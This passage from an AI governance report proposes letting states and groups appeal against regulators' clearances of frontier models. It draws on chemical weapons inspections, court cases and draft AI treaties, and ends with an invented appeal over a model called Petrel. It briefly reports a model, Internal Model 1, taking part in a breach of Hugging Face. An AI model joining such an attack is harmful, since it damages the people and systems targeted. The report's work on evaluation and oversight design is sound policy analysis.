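An agreement between states could let every member appeal against any clearance, just as EU member states can sue without showing that a decision affects them. States can pay for experts, and some have intelligence that no campaign group could get. But a government may stay silent to protect its trade with the developer's country, or because it wants the same leniency for its own developers. Governments have hardly ever complained to the Aarhus Committee, so they might rarely use a right of appeal reserved for states.

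Campaign groups and scientists are more likely to object, which raises the problem of workload. The EU courts' test of individual concern would limit the number of appeals, but only by barring almost everyone from appealing.

Filtering appeals by their content would make more sense. A challenger might have to identify a flaw in the tests, a misreading of the trigger or a new result, and the reviewing body could reject anything else with brief reasons. AI systems can now write plausible technical objections cheaply, so a small fee like Ireland's €220 may also be necessary.

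### The challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member state demand an inspection of any site in another member state to check whether that state is complying, and the other members can't easily block the demand. The state sends its request to the Director-General and the 41-state Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections.

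The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members (31) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The state that made the request and the state to be inspected can't vote. Preparations go ahead in the meantime.

This puts the burden of gathering votes on the inspection's opponents rather than its supporters. The Council normally decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, according to OPCW's *Executive Council*, so an inspection would ordinarily need 28 votes. Instead, it goes ahead if 11 members do not vote against it.

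However, OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no state had requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the convention took effect, and July 2025. States had instead asked for other kinds of mission, in places including Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but that can't be the whole explanation, because governments have accused one another of breaking the convention without demanding an inspection. A demand amounts to a public accusation of cheating, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the state that asked for it.

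An appeal against an AI clearance might be easier to bring, since it could simply claim that the evaluators made a mistake. The voting rule would transfer well, so that an appeal by any member state could lead to a new test unless three-quarters of a council voted within days to reject it as frivolous.

### Draft agreements to halt AI

The most detailed draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. These two countries would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The draft models its challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but requires the Council's consensus for each one. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites.

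Their draft relies mainly on limits on computing power, which leave less to dispute than capability triggers do. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either country can block the other's run before it starts, without persuading anyone. This power is stronger than a reverse appeal, and no other member has it.

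Once a run is under way, a technical body can pause it if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This is a capability trigger, though a vague one. The United States and China can each veto the body's decisions, so China could cancel a pause on a Chinese model. But if the body saw no reason for a pause, the United States could not impose one, because the Council can act on its own initiative only by consensus. At this stage, the draft creates something like a one-way right of appeal, but gives it to the developer's government instead of the developer.

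The draft's articles on training, inspections, disputes and model tests contain no express right to appeal against a clearance. Any member can raise a concern about how the agreement is working, and the member it complains about must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and reply within five days. That wording is broad enough to cover a doubtful clearance. But the complaint goes to another state, not to the technical body that made the decision, and then to the Council if it isn't resolved. Under the draft, the United States and China are also entitled to all the technical body's information, while other members may get only a summary of test results.

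The lack of an express appeal is a weakness even when judged by the draft's own aims. The draft lets members sabotage or attack another country's AI facilities as a last resort if there is credible evidence of a prohibited attempt to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues chose deadlines of hours and days for disputes in the hope that members would wait for a ruling before taking such action. A state that believed the technical body had wrongly cleared a model would have more reason to wait if it could appeal.

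An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), provides for a conference at least once a year to discuss changes to its thresholds. The conference could lower a threshold that proved too generous, but it would be a slow way to correct a mistake about one model.

### Contesting secret test results

The test results may include trade secrets and dangerous details, so a challenger can't expect to see the whole file.

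Cleared experts could read the evaluation file on the challenger's behalf. British courts use a similar arrangement in some national security cases, where a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues against the government. Once they have seen that evidence, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with the person they represent. This restriction would matter less in an AI appeal, because an expert can often see from the file alone that the evaluators withheld an obvious tool from the model, whereas a special advocate may need information from the client, such as an alibi.

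The challenger still has to trust the experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest safeguards for auditors that would suit these experts too, including disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before anyone moves between auditing and the industry. They also propose that only some of the auditors see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

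Independent retesting reduces the challenger's need to see the file. The challenger describes a better test, and a separate team runs it on the model and reports the result. A scientist with a new way of prompting models, for example, could submit it confidentially without learning anything about the original tests.

The retesters would need to know that the company had given them the right model, with its full abilities. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits and don't consider the top two feasible yet. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. A company that wanted to mislead the retesters might therefore succeed, though it would have to lie to them, which is riskier than quietly benefiting from weak tests.

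Challengers also need enough public information to know there is something to contest. A regulator could publish how many attempts the evaluators allowed, which tools the model had and how far it fell short of the trigger, without revealing the tasks.

Secrecy can also be unfair to developers, as it was to Sony and Bertelsmann when the lower court relied on Impala's confidential documents. The developer, or cleared experts acting for it, should be able to examine the challenger's method before the reviewers rule.

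### Checking the reasons or testing again

A court that checks reasons can deal with a regulator that ignored its own rules, as the EPA did with its cancer guidelines. It doesn't need laboratories or access to the model, and it leaves technical judgements to people who understand them. But it may miss a weak test procedure that the regulator followed carefully, because the file will contain a consistent set of reassuring results.

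Retesting can reveal that kind of error, but it is expensive and the second team may be less competent than the first. It doesn't help if everyone agrees on what the model did but disagrees about what "many hardened real-world critical systems" means. The kind of review should therefore depend on the ground of appeal. Lawyers and technical experts can settle the meaning of a trigger from documents, but a complaint about weak elicitation requires a new test.

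Repeated appeals create a statistical problem. Suppose that each test wrongly flags 5% of models that are below the trigger. If a rival state forces five independent retests of such a model, the chance that at least one of them flags it is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

The reviewers should ask whether the model has shown the dangerous ability itself or only scored well on an easier substitute. They shouldn't simply average the results, because one real success at a dangerous task can outweigh many failures. They could also refuse a new test unless the challenger proposes a method that nobody has tried on the model.

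### Whether release waits

If the developer can release the model during the appeal, the harm may happen before the ruling. This matters most when the developer publishes the model's weights, because people who have downloaded them can keep using them whatever the reviewers decide. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it, but an attacker may have needed only a few days of access to do harm.

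Automatic suspension also has a drawback, since anyone with the right to appeal could delay a safe model. Apple abandoned its Irish data centre after objectors delayed it for almost three years, and AI developers would lose a commercial lead in much less time than that.

A compromise would be a short wait after every clearance, perhaps two weeks, during which challengers could file an appeal. The reviewers could extend the wait if the appeal looked serious. They should be more willing to extend it for a model whose weights will be published than for one the company can withdraw.

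Delaying release would not protect anyone from a model that was already dangerous inside the company. Internal Model 1 took part in the Hugging Face breach although OpenAI never meant to release it. In such a case, the reviewers would also have to suspend some internal uses, which would be more disruptive than delaying release because the company's own research may depend on them.

### A halt or only a new decision

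Courts usually send a decision back instead of replacing it with their own, partly because the regulator knows the subject better. The regulator can then reach the same result with better reasons, as the Commission did with Sony BMG. Four years after a court annulled its finding on glyphosate, EPA still hadn't replaced it.

If reviewers could order a halt themselves, the regulator couldn't delay in this way. But governments may not accept an agreement under which outside experts can stop a national project. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a related proposal, in which a council of experts decides when it is safe to relax such an agreement. He points out that a state might disagree with the council because they weigh unemployment and catastrophic risks differently, or because one is more cautious overall. States would see the council as a limit on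 their sovereignty and be less willing to join. This objection is weaker when reviewers only apply a trigger states have already agreed on, though a vague trigger would leave the reviewers much of the same discretion.

The reviewers could also annul the clearance and let the regulator decide again, with the model suspended until it does. The regulator would keep its role, but neither it nor the developer would gain from delay. To protect the developer, the agreement could set a deadline for the new decision. EU merger law treats a merger as cleared if the regulator misses its deadline, but the agreement should not adopt that rule, because a regulator could then restore the clearance by doing nothing.

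A model is easier to halt before it is released. Once hospitals and businesses depend on it, a halt causes harm of its own, and reviewers may hesitate to order one. The US judges who rejected EPA's cancer finding on glyphosate refused to cancel its registration for that reason.

### Objections to reverse appeals

One argument for allowing appeals against halts but not clearances is that a halt takes something from an identifiable company, while a clearance only slightly raises everyone's risk. Legal systems tend to give a hearing to the person whose freedom they restrict. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a model should be able to contest a decision to halt it.

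Small risks to many people can add up to more than one company's loss. Suppose that a halt would cost the developer $500 million, and that releasing the model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, spread evenly over 100 million people. The expected damage is $1 billion, twice the developer's loss, but each person's share is only $10, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. The spread of the risk is therefore a reason to let a state or group appeal on the public's behalf, while the developer's larger individual stake justifies a full right to reply.

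Abuse by rival states is a more difficult problem. Finke expects that some actors may try to keep limits on AI in place after development has become safe. He assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Appeals that delayed every American release by seven weeks would remove almost a quarter of that lead, so a rival state could gain considerably by filing a few well-written complaints.

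The Chemical Weapons Convention has some protections against abusive challenges. A state that requests an inspection must supply the information behind its suspicion, and afterwards the Council considers whether the state abused its right and whether it should pay some of the costs. An AI agreement would need larger penalties, or a temporary loss of the right to appeal, because the costs of an inspection would be trivial compared with the value of delaying a leading AI model.

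Applying every ruling to all members would also help. A state that persuaded reviewers to read a trigger strictly would then have to accept the same reading for its own developers. This would not deter a state with no advanced developers, but that state would gain less from the delay.

Reviewers shouldn't reject an appeal merely because the challenger has a selfish motive. Romania had one in the Bystroe Canal case and was still right. No state has demanded a challenge inspection, but that is weak evidence that rivals would show similar restraint over AI, because delaying a chemical plant by a few days brings little commercial benefit.

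People who object to a clearance need a right of appeal, even though the regulator can usually revisit its decision. Revisiting is the quickest remedy when the regulator is willing, but it may not want to admit a mistake. Developers need an appeal against a halt for the same reason, and few people would deny them one just because the regulator can lift the halt whenever it likes.

### Retesting, dissents and automatic second reviews

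Other safeguards don't depend on someone being willing to bring a challenge. A regulator could retest every cleared model on fixed dates, for example every three months, which would reveal some capabilities that the first tests missed. Brundage and colleagues would add reviews after major changes and serious incidents, and automated monitoring in between. Scheduled retesting is probably the best response to improvements in elicitation, but it won't correct a regulator's misreading of the trigger. Regulators also miss deadlines, as EPA did in its review of glyphosate.

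Publishing dissents would take less work. If some of the regulator's scientists think a model has reached the trigger, the regulator could publish their reasons without the dangerous details. Criticism from EPA's own scientists helped the court see what was wrong with the agency's finding on glyphosate. But some scientists might keep quiet to avoid a public quarrel, and a dissent has no effect unless somebody can act on it.

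An automatic second review would send every clearance to another team. For example, the invented regulator from the start of the report cleared 800 models, including 40 dangerous ones. Suppose the second team's tests also detect 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of the others. Alternatively, the second team might share the first team's blind spots and detect only 20% of the dangerous models the first team missed. In the last row, challengers appeal against 100 of the cleared models, including 20 of the 40 dangerous ones, and an independent team retests those 100.

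| | Models retested | False clearances found | New false halts | False clearances left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second look | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Automatic review, independent tests | 800 | 32 | 38 | 8 |
| Automatic review, shared blind spots | 800 | 8 | 38 | 32 |
| Appeals against 100 models | 100 | 16 | 4 | 24 |

If the second team's tests are independent of the first team's, the automatic review finds twice as many false clearances as the appeals do, but it needs eight times as many retests and causes more than nine times as many false halts. If the second team shares the first team's blind spots, the automatic review finds only half as many false clearances as the appeals do.

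The advantage of appeals depends on the challengers choosing models well. If they picked 100 models at random, about five would be dangerous, and the retests would find four of them. A regulator with few staff could save the automatic review for models that came close to the trigger and leave the rest to appeals.

### An invented appeal

Suppose a company trains a model called Petrel, and an agreement sets a trigger at completing 20 of 40 difficult hacking tasks. Petrel completes nine, so the regulator clears it. The published summary shows that the evaluators allowed only one attempt at each task. A neighbouring state appeals, arguing that a real attacker would try many times. When an independent team allows ten attempts at each task, Petrel completes 22.

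The table shows how this appeal would proceed under a slow procedure and a fast one. The slow procedure uses the delays in the Sony/BMG case, counted from the day the challenger receives the decision, and the fast one is hypothetical.

| Weeks after the clearance | Slow procedure | Fast procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company releases Petrel | Petrel has to wait two weeks |
| 2 | | The state appeals, and the reviewers extend the wait |
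| 3 to 6 | | An independent team retests Petrel |
| 7 | | The reviewers annul the clearance, and Petrel stays unreleased |
| 10 | The state sues | |
| 94 | The court annuls the clearance | |
| 158 | The regulator decides again | |

Seven weeks is also about how long a leading model typically stays ahead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives this as the median time a model has spent at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of language model performance from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for roughly a year, longer than any model since. Under the slow procedure, even a model that matched GPT-4's record would have lost its lead before the court ruled.

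The court could do some good by stopping Petrel even after 94 weeks, since a model can still be harmful after better ones are released. By then, however, attackers would have had almost two years to use it, and the regulator might have cleared a dozen models more capable than Petrel using tests that allowed one attempt at each task. The ruling would probably matter more for the regulator's later tests than for Petrel.

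The fast procedure prevents this, but a failed appeal would still seriously harm a developer. If Petrel had completed only 14 tasks in the retest, the company could have released it in week 7, after waiting as long as a typical lead lasts. A competitor might have overtaken the company in the meantime.

The regulator could have avoided much of this delay by publishing its test plan before testing the model. The neighbouring state could then have objected to the one-attempt limit while Petrel was still in training, and the evaluators could have allowed ten attempts from the start. Appeals after the clearance would still be necessary for new evidence and mistakes that nobody could have seen in the plan.
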